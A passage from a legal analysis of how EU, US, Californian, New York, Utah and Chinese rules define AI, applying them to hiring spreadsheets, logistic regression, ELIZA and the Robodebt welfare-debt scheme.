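California's rules against employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, contain a similar exclusion with a different limit. The definition quoted in Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* covers systems that make a decision or facilitate human decision-making about an employment benefit, such as a job or a promotion. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, reports that the rules exclude word processors, spreadsheets and map navigation, among other technologies, "provided that these technologies do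 not make a decision regarding an employment benefit".

These rules, like the privacy rules, cover a hiring spreadsheet that rejects applicants automatically. If a recruiter reads every application, the spreadsheet only facilitates the decision, so the rules exclude it. A small custom program that does the same arithmetic for the same recruiter also facilitates the decision and poses the same risk to applicants, but the rules probably cover it because it is not a spreadsheet.

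The inconsistency harms applicants less than it might, because an employer's duty not to discriminate does not depend on which program adds up the scores. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the rules as clarifying how existing anti-discrimination law applies to automated systems.

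### Human-written rules in US agencies

US federal agencies use the definition in section 238(g), which by its wording covers the thermostat. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to interpret it in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced one from 2024. OMB excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats routine clerical steps) and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly.

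The memorandum's next instruction is that no system is too simple to count as AI, however few parameters it has and whatever type of model it uses. This is compatible with the previous instruction, which concerns where a system's behaviour comes from, not how simple it is. Under the European Commission's approach, by contrast, a system can learn from data and still be excluded for being too basic.

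OMB's exclusion removes ELIZA, MYCIN, the textbook chess program, the thermostat and the hand-weighted spreadsheet, because people wrote all their rules. MENACE stays within the definition because, although Michie wrote the rule for adjusting the odds, the odds themselves depend on past games. Deep Blue also stays within it, because its opening scores came from data and the exclusion applies only to systems whose behaviour comes entirely from human-defined rules.

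| System | EU guidelines | California privacy rules | OMB memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| MYCIN, with a doctor deciding | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Minimax chess program | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Deep Blue | Unclear | Outside | Inside |
| MENACE, Pegasus program | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Thermostat | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet, recruiter reviews every application | Outside | Outside | Outside |
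| Hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet, automatic rejection | Outside | Inside | Outside |

The Californian verdicts follow from the definition's reference to decisions and personal information. The games and the thermostat process no personal information. ELIZA may receive some, but it makes no decisions. MYCIN only makes a recommendation, which a doctor can reject. The spreadsheet that turns people away without review is the most harmful item in the table, and only the Californian rules cover it.

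OMB's exclusion has the same weakness as the EU's. The memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as their access to credit, jobs or government services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide whether someone remains eligible for benefits is high-impact. A program that stops benefits by applying fixed rules can do the same harm, but OMB excludes it without considering its impact. The exclusion could also be challenged because section 238(g) includes systems designed to think or act like a human without requiring them to learn, and a memorandum cannot amend a statute.

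The Advancing American AI Act, which OMB quotes, contains a different kind of exclusion. Its definition of an "AI system" leaves out any common commercial product with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. Most exclusions remove software that contains no AI, but this one removes software because the AI inside it has become ordinary, so a feature could be covered at first and excluded once it becomes popular.

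### What agencies counted as AI

Federal law requires agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, so officials have had to apply these definitions to thousands of real systems. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, checked the early inventories in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and 15 of those 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

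FedScoop's *DHS’s initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn’t AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security listed a predictive model for sharing information about cyber threats, then told GAO that the entry was "incorrectly characterized as AI". It was one of only two cybersecurity uses among the department's 21 entries. Officials had reviewed all 21 but relied on the units that submitted them and never checked whether each was AI. Without such a check, an exclusion based on how a system works is of little use.

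OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructed agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure what to list in their 2025 inventories. That is a reasonable rule for a public list, since an unnecessary entry does little harm and a missing one may keep the public from learning about a system. OMB also decided that listing every use of AI in commercial software was impracticable, so agencies may report 20 common uses collectively, such as sorting incoming email, drafting documents and unlocking phones by face recognition. High-impact uses still need individual entries, even if they rely on commercial products.

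The number of AI uses reported by US federal agencies has risen quickly. GAO found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), Das, Vashistha and colleagues counted 710 entries in the government-wide inventory for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Agencies certainly adopted more AI in those years, but the questions and reporting rules also changed with each release, so the increase reflects both.

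Das and colleagues matched entries across years to see how agencies described the same systems. This was hard because the inventories had no lasting identification numbers and agencies often renamed systems. OMB merged the 2024 risk categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into "high-impact" for 2025. Of 272 matched uses in the older categories, 44 were not classed as high-impact. Agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44, and most gave no reason for the change or used a template sentence.

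Das and colleagues concluded that gains and losses in reported information depended more on which agency was reporting than on the system. For four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

These checks can only catch errors in what agencies chose to list. GAO could find a predictive model that did not belong in an inventory. But if an agency leaves out a benefits program because the program follows only human-defined rules, nothing in the inventory would prompt an outsider to question that decision.

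## Formulas fitted to data: logistic regression and scoring sheets

The exclusions for spreadsheets and fixed rules depend on whether people or data supplied a program's rules. In the hiring spreadsheet, only the weights might differ. The employer could pick them by hand or calculate them from records of past employees using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Lenders have scored borrowers this way for decades, so banks care a great deal whether the EU's AI Act treats the method as AI.

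### Two spreadsheets with the same results

Suppose the employer has kept the three scores that each past hire received as an applicant, along with a note of whether that person did well in the job. Logistic regression multiplies each score by a coefficient, adds the results and adds a constant. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of doing well. Suppose the fitting gives

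log-odds = 0.05 × skills + 0.03 × experience + 0.02 × application − 6

These coefficients are a tenth of the weights the employer picked by hand, so the formula can be shortened to

log-odds = 0.1 × score − 6

where "score" is the spreadsheet's old total. The applicant with a total of 72 has log-odds of 1.2. The odds are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.77.

A total of 70 gives a probability of 0.731. If markers use whole numbers, the next lower total is 69.9, which gives 0.729. A cut-off of 0.73 therefore selects the same people as a cut-off of 70.

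To find the coefficients, a computer starts with a guess and calculates the probability it gives to each past hire's actual result. With the coefficients above, a hire with a total of 72 had a 0.77 chance of doing well, so if that hire did well, the probability of the result is 0.77. A hire with a total of 65 had a 0.62 chance of doing well, so if that hire did badly, the probability of the result is 0.38. The computer multiplies these probabilities together for all past hires and adjusts the coefficients until the product is as large as possible. People choose the three scores and the shape of the formula, and the data determine the coefficients. The spreadsheet then only does arithmetic with those fixed coefficients.

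Both spreadsheets reject an applicant with 68 points, so the law's purpose gives no reason to cover only one of them. But where the weights came from should affect what the employer has to check. If managers judged some groups of employees unfairly, fitting can unintentionally carry that unfairness into the weights. The records also cover only people the employer hired, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have done. A duty to examine the data therefore makes sense only for the fitted version. Hand-picked weights have a different weakness, since there may be no evidence that they predict anything.

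The EU definition separates fitted formulas from hand-written ones, since recital 12 includes machine learning and excludes human-written rules. The European Commission's example is a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". The fitted spreadsheet learns in the same way from past hires labelled as good or bad. It would clearly fall within the definition if the Commission had not added paragraph 42 to its guidelines.

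### Two readings of paragraph 42

In that paragraph the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". (Linear regression is the equivalent method for predicting a quantity, such as a salary.) It reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

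Many readers took this to exclude regression. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for banks and insurers, treats linear and logistic regression as explicitly out of scope. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) says more cautiously that these methods "could fall out of scope".

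On the other reading, the Commission excluded only tools that make such calculations faster. In a 2026 workshop paper, *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada judges this the more likely meaning. The grammar supports her, because the sentence mentions regression only as an example of what the excluded systems speed up. The Commission's two examples also support her, since neither resembles a regression that scores people. In one, machine learning approximates the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based weather model. In the other, it predicts demand so that a satellite network can share out power and bandwidth.

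The Commission's reasoning fits the banks' reading better. If software that speeds up a regression does only basic data processing, it is hard to see why the regression itself does more. The Commission also hints that many years of use suggest basic processing, which is true of logistic regression but hardly of machine-learning shortcuts for weather models.

The confusion probably has a political origin. In late 2024 the Commission told representatives of EU countries that it considered these techniques AI, according to *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Two months later, a dispute between its departments over logistic regression delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The day after that report, *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's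 definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the published text as excluding logistic regression, as the banks had asked. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, credits lobbying by itself and other financial groups with moving the Commission towards a narrower definition, but concedes that the result is still open to interpretation.

The Commission writes that long use "could be" an indication that a system is not AI, but it does not explain whether the method or the particular system has to be old. A hiring spreadsheet fitted last week uses a method that is many decades old. Long use would be a poor test even if this were clear. Spam filters that learn from labelled emails have been common since the early 2000s, so the test would also count against the Commission's own example of AI. The Act already deals with old systems separately, by exempting many of those on the market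 before a cut-off date.

### Regression that decides about people

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Act covers logistic regression outside the context of paragraph 42, which concerns optimisation. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computing performance with adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL reasons that when an authority uses regression to assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits, the regression adjusts a model that makes decisions, so the Act covers it.

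The Commission is discussing systems that adjust themselves, but a fitted regression stays fixed once it is in use, so ICCL's conclusion holds only if the fitting itself counts as the adjustment. Under Article 3(1), a system's status as AI also doesn't depend on whether it decides about people, which is a question for the risk criterion.

ICCL's other argument, based on Recital 12, is better. Under the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL points out that any one of the three is enough. A regression fitted to past cases is a model, and the computer learned its coefficients from data. The Commission therefore contradicts the recital when it accepts that a model can infer but still calls it basic data processing. A court would probably give the recital more weight, since it is part of the Act and the guidelines do not bind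 the courts.

The European Banking Federation and six other associations made the credit industry's case in *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), issued while legislators were settling the details of the Act. They described traditional scoring as rule-based, transparent and unable to keep learning, and proposed a recital under which the Act would cover regression only when developers combined it with machine learning. The final recital 12 contains no such passage.

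"Rule-based" is accurate for the hand-weighted spreadsheet but misleading for a fitted one, because the numbers in a fitted rule come from data. Regression is also not the only kind of model that stops learning once it is in use. Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional, and few banks' models would count as AI if it were required. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The banks mainly used models built from decision trees, with neural networks mostly for fraud, and none let a model go on learning after release.

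The industry's strongest argument is that these formulas are transparent. In the fitted hiring formula, each extra point on the total multiplies the odds of success by about 1.1, and anyone with the formula can check that. The European Central Bank (2026) likewise wrote, in a formal opinion on the amendments to the Act, that regression has a small, stable set of parameters and lacks the "black-box" character that the strictest rules are meant to address. The German Banking Industry Committee adds that banks already validate and monitor these models under financial supervision, so the Act would regulate them twice.

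These are reasons for lighter duties, but they don't show that regression falls outside Article 3(1), which does not mention transparency. The European Central Bank, for example, asked legislators to take regression for credit scoring out of the high-risk class, not to declare that it isn't AI. AFME, a bankers' association, argues in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that static regression is not AI, but that if it is, it should at least not be high-risk. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe also opposes that fallback, pointing to the effects of regression on credit, insurance prices and welfare. Existing supervision covers only some uses of regression. Bank supervisors do not look at an employer's hiring spreadsheet, but excluding regression from the definition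 would exclude it there as well.

The German committee accepts that regression can sometimes be part of an AI system. If the surrounding software keeps retraining the model or generating new variables for it, the committee would assess the whole system and could count it as AI. That is sensible, but it means the same formula can fall inside or outside the definition depending on the software around it.

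The matter is still unsettled. In April 2026 the committee wrote that it saw signs the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering and might extend the definition to common statistical methods.

### A test on a medical questionnaire

Villalobos-Quesada, a researcher at Leiden University Medical Centre, applied the definition to a real regression called SPIDeRR, which estimates the probability that someone with joint or muscle complaints has one of several rheumatic diseases. Researchers chose its variables for their medical relevance, and a computer estimated the coefficients from answers to an online questionnaire about symptoms, earlier diagnoses and basic personal details. Patients and doctors do not yet use it in practice.

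The NAIS framework (Navigating the AI System Definition under the AI Act) turns the Commission's seven elements into questions. Each question requires a yes or no and an explanation. Autonomy and inference have separate questions for development and use, because a system can have a property in one phase but not the other.

| Element | Question | Answer for SPIDeRR |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Did people develop it on machines, and does it run on them? | Yes, it is software |
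| Autonomy in use | Does it start or carry out any process without human intervention? | No, a user enters the data and requests the result |
| Autonomy in development | The same question about training | Yes, the computer estimated the coefficients once a researcher had started it |
| Adaptiveness | Does it change after release? | No |
| Objectives | Are its objectives explicit or implicit? | Explicit: to estimate the probability of disease |
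| Inference in use | Does it derive outputs by learning, reasoning or modelling? | No, or very little: a person could do the sums by hand |
| Inference in development | Did it derive a model or parameters from data? | Yes, the coefficients |
| Outputs | Does it produce predictions or similar outputs? | Yes, a risk score or category |
| Influence | Can its outputs influence an environment? | Yes, through patients, doctors and health records |

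Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm conclusion. SPIDeRR clearly meets the elements that ordinary software also meets, so the result depends on autonomy and inference, which the system shows mainly in development. She notes that the Act regulates products on the market, which suggests giving more weight to how a system behaves in use. But the Commission writes that the elements need not be present in both development and use, which suggests that development can be enough.

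Her answers support a firmer conclusion than she gives. She finds no autonomy in use because a person has to start the process, but under the Commission's guidelines a system that needs typed input can still be autonomous. The guidelines also tie inference mainly to the building phase, where she answers yes. On the Commission's reading of both elements, SPIDeRR falls under the definition unless an exclusion applies, and she found that it did not seem to match any. The remaining doubt comes from paragraph 42 and from the vague exclusion for systems that perform no better than "a basic statistical learning rule".

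Under the framework, the two hiring spreadsheets would get the same answer to every question about their use. They differ only on autonomy and inference in development, which an applicant never sees.

Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has already seen organisations treat simple statistical tools as AI in case the definition covers them. This takes time and money, but the extra checks may be worthwhile for a tool that estimates disease risk.

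### COMPAS and the argument about evasion

In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue against excluding simple tools. Two of the co-authors, Hermanns and Lauber-Rönsberg, had defended a reading in 2024 that leaves out most rule-based systems. The 2026 paper uses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, to show that technically simple software can have high-risk results. Meinel and colleagues warn that excluding such software could allow regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose a design because the law does not cover it. They see a particular danger in rule-based systems that contain the results of statistics or machine learning.

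COMPAS also weakens the argument from transparency, because its developer has treated the calculation as a trade secret and defendants cannot check it, however simple it may be. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Read literally, the Commission's exclusion for performance that a basic statistical rule can match might therefore cover COMPAS, even though it affects whether people go to prison.

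In the hiring example, an employer could try to disguise a fitted formula as a hand-weighted one. The employer fits the formula, multiplies the coefficients by ten, and types the results (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) into a new spreadsheet with a cut-off of 70. That file is identical to the hand-weighted version. Recital 12 excludes only rules defined "solely" by people, so the employer should not escape the law this way, but an authority would need records of the fitting to prove what happened.

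How much an employer could gain depends on the law.

| Definition | Weights set by hand | Weights fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| EU, recital 12 alone | Outside | Inside |
| EU, with the Commission's guidelines | Outside | Unclear |
| OMB memorandum | Outside | Inside |
| Texas | Unclear | Inside |
| California privacy rules, automatic rejection | Inside | Inside |

A spreadsheet with weights fitted to data falls outside the exclusion for human-written rules in the memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB). Deriving coefficients from known cases also comes close to the ordinary meaning of "infer", the word used in the Texas definition. Only under the Californian rules does the source of the weights not matter to an employer, because those rules depend on whether a person reviews the result.

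The incentive that the other laws create has some merit. A bank that replaces an opaque neural network with a short formula its customers can read has arguably made them better off, and lawmakers might welcome that. But customers benefit only if the company really changes its method and discloses the formula, and copying fitted numbers into a spreadsheet does neither. Meinel and colleagues would judge a system by its "limited controllability" instead of its technical complexity.

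## Chatbot laws applied to ELIZA

A scoring formula affects people through the decisions that others base on it, but a chatbot affects its users directly, because they may take it for a human being, confide in it or grow attached to it. Legislators in the United States, the EU and China have written laws about these effects. Most of the laws contain an AI clause, which limits the law to a technology such as "artificial intelligence" or "generative AI", and an experience clause, which limits it to conversations with certain features, such as human-like replies or a lasting relationship.

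ELIZA is a good test of chatbot laws because it only finds keywords and fills in reply templates, yet its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, a role that several of these laws address. The verdicts below assume that a company puts the 1966 program and that script on a public website today.

### A bot law that does not mention AI

California's 2018 bot law does not require a bot to use AI. The definition in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". ELIZA would meet this definition if it answered visitors through such an account. People write the software behind every bot, so the law would cover almost nothing if a lawyer could exempt ELIZA by arguing that a person wrote all its templates.

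Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A free ELIZA that only listens therefore does not break this law, even if visitors believe they are writing to a doctor. If the program posed as a human therapist to sell them a course of treatment, its operator could be liable.

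The law still covers a lot despite its limit to sales and votes. Sampson and Van Eecke report in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers have generally read the commercial half to include any customer-service bot. The definition has not been amended since large language models arrived. A bill to rewrite it, listed in LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025.

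### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the Commission's guidance as non-binding but intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

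ELIZA's only function is to interact directly with people. Whether it is obvious to them that they are talking to a program depends on the setting. It would be obvious on a page headed "Try a chatbot from 1966", but not in an unlabelled chat window on a counselling site. ELIZA meets the experience clause but fails the AI clause, because recital 12 puts it outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The operator of the counselling site therefore has no duty under Article 50(1).

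Visitors to the counselling site need to know that no human is reading their messages, and this matters equally whether the program is a script or a neural network. The best defence of the EU's choice is that its consumer rules fill the gap, because they already forbid businesses from misleading customers. Those rules would probably not cover a volunteer who runs the site and sells nothing.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

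California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), regulates "companion chatbots". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* reproduces the definition. The AI clause is California's usual inference wording, with no exception for human-written rules, so ELIZA's status under it is unclear. The experience clause has several parts:

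- **A natural-language interface.** ELIZA has one, since users type ordinary English.
- **"Adaptive, human-like responses".** The replies imitate a therapist. They are adaptive if the word means that they change with what the user types, but not if it means that the program learns.
- **Capable of meeting a user's social needs**, including by showing human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". ELIZA stores some remarks for use later in the same conversation, but Weizenbaum's account describes no record of users from one conversation to the next.

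It is unclear whether ELIZA meets the last part of the definition. It cannot recognise a returning user, so it hardly sustains a relationship. But a lonely person might still come back to it every evening, and the law refers to the user's social needs.

New York's law on "AI companions" is easier to apply. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) contains the same 2019 wording as federal law, including the three steps of perceiving, building models and using model inference. The federal statute leaves it unclear whether those steps are conditions, but New York makes them conditions by joining them to the main sentence with "and that uses". ELIZA builds no model from what people type, so it falls outside the definition of AI. The definition of an AI companion also mentions generative AI and emotion-recognition algorithms, but New York defines both as forms of AI, so ELIZA cannot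 qualify through either term.

An AI companion must also simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

1. Keeping information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences in order to personalise the conversation. ELIZA stores a few remarks but no preferences, so it fails.
2. Asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response. This is unclear, because ELIZA writes only when the user has typed something, but it sometimes returns to an earlier remark about the user's family.
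3. Sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user. ELIZA plainly does so.

ELIZA would therefore fall outside New York's law even if the state dropped its AI clause. The law's first two conditions, stored history and unsolicited prompts, describe the software more than the user's feelings, so an operator might avoid the law by switching off a chatbot's memory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as slightly broader because it mentions neither condition.

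The duties in New York's law fit ELIZA better than the law's definition does. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. ELIZA's therapist script has no such protocol, and its templates can turn a statement of despair into a question just as they do a remark about boats. A scriptwriter could fix this within the 1966 design by giving words about suicide the highest keyword rank and attaching a helpline number to them.

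### Therapy in Utah and emotional services in China

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots covers the role that ELIZA imitated. It applies to chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person has with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also have presented the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. ELIZA would meet every condition except the use of generative AI if its supplier advertised it as a therapist, because Utah defines generative AI as a system trained on data and ELIZA was not trained.

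Utah also excludes technology that provides only scripted output, such as guided meditations. That makes sense for a recording, which plays the same words to everyone. ELIZA's output is scripted too, but the program prompts people to describe their troubles and builds its replies from their answers.

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services for the public that use AI technology to simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style in ongoing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full *Interim Measures* (2026) lists emotional care, companionship and support as examples. The text does not define AI technology, so it is unclear whether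 ELIZA would count as AI under the rules, although specialists called the program AI when it was new.

The experience clause is also hard to apply. ELIZA's script copies a therapist's manner of speaking and offers a kind of emotional support, but ELIZA has very little personality. The measures also do not specify how long an interaction must last to be "ongoing". In *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interactive Services and Its Realisation*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions of the core concepts and propose combining a general description with a list of examples.

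| Law | AI clause | Experience clause | ELIZA overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | None | Inside | Inside |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Outside | Inside, unless its nature is obvious | Outside |
| California SB 243 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York AI companions | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Utah mental-health chatbots | Outside | Inside, if presented as therapy | Outside |
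| China human-like services | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How people respond to ELIZA

Leaving ELIZA out of chatbot laws matters only if it can mislead or affect people, and Weizenbaum thought it could. He reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could continue in private. These are anecdotes, and he gave no count of the people who reacted this way.

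Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a program, so a notice that ELIZA was not human would have told her nothing new. Disclosure rules protect people from deception, but people can become attached to a program even when they know it is not human. That is a reason for companion chatbot laws to add other duties, such as protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides better measurements of deception. It is a fuller report of the experiment in which people tried to tell ELIZA and modern chatbots from humans. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. In each round, the judge talked to a human and a machine side by side for up to five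 minutes. A judge guessing at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

The researchers gave some of the language models a persona, instructing them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, running its therapist script, to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. They later repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

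| System | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

Judges mistook ELIZA for the human in 31 of 133 short games. People on a real website might do worse, because these judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and could compare the two. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) had found a similar rate for ELIZA, 22%, slightly above that of the best version of GPT-3.5 in that experiment.

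Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, see the result for ELIZA as a sign that the five-minute experiment was badly designed. Participants switched between the roles of judge and witness, took no quiz on the instructions, and earned no bonus for a correct answer. This objection is serious for a test of machine intelligence but matters less for a disclosure law, which has to protect people who are not paying close attention.

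Many judges picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected AI to behave. One thought that an AI would not "be so rude". Users in 1966 did not have these expectations, which will have changed again by 2036. An experience clause that asks whether people would be misled does not depend on a system's technique, but its result can change as people get used to new machines.

The figures also weaken the case for an AI clause. In the five-minute games, the difference between how convincing GPT-4.5 and ELIZA were was not statistically significant until the researchers gave GPT-4.5 a persona, which doubled the rate at which it passed as human. In three of the six laws, GPT-4.5 meets the AI clause even without the persona, while ELIZA does not. The AI clauses do not take into account the human-written instructions that made GPT-4.5 convincing.

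Legislators can reply that scripts are a minor concern. A company that replaced GPT-5 with ELIZA to avoid a companion law would lose most of what attracts its users, so companies have less reason to exploit the gap in the law here than in hiring. The gap matters most for low-budget services that already run on scripts, such as a counselling site that cannot afford anything better.

### Game characters and phone menus

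The problem with experience clauses is that many harmless products hold human-like conversations. A character in a romance game may be written to meet a player's social needs, and a phone menu talks to callers. An AI clause used to exclude such products because they followed scripts. Developers can now build them on language models, which the clause covers, so legislators have written exemptions.

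SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or certain other business purposes. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, it also does not cover stand-alone devices that respond to voice commands, such as digital assistants. Video-game characters are exempt only if they talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game character running ELIZA's therapist script would not qualify, because the script encourages players to talk about their own unhappiness.

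None of the laws requires much of phone menus. California's bot law covers only online accounts, and most phone menus fall under the customer-service exemptions in the companion laws. In the EU, a recorded voice that asks callers to press 1 for billing needs no disclosure because it is obviously a machine. If the menu were replaced by a language model with a lifelike voice, its provider would have to make sure that callers know they are talking to a machine.

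New York's law has no exemption for games, but most game characters do not meet its three conditions because they do not ask players about their real lives. The law does exempt any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measures (2025) did not include the word "ongoing" or a list of excluded services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction.

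A work assistant that comforts a lonely employee every night stays exempt under New York's rule as long as its maker designed and marketed it mainly for efficiency. Under China's rule, it loses its exclusion once the emotional conversations become ongoing, however its maker advertises it.

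## Risk criteria applied to simple systems that affect people

Someone typing to ELIZA knows that a conversation is going on, but people affected by software that calculates debts or sorts claims may first hear of it when a letter arrives. Risk criteria are meant to identify this kind of software. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of them because it did enormous harm using little more than simple division.

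### How Robodebt worked

The Australian government ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of earning more than they had declared. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the program compared the two:

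1. It took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person could not provide it, the department demanded money back.

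Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The program treats their A$26,000 for the year as A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights.

For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the program calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

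The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who need benefits for part of a year usually need them because their income has changed, so the error mainly affected the people the scheme was checking.

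Averaging could have been a reasonable way to choose which records to check. Government staff had previously investigated mismatches and collected records from employers. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the program's estimate, sometimes of wages from years earlier. The arithmetic is the same in both uses, so a law can distinguish them only by how officials use the result.

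According to Mortgage Business, Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government later cancelled or refunded the debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* also reports about A$112 million in compensation paid in 2022 and a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Reuters (2025) reports that the inquiry also found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

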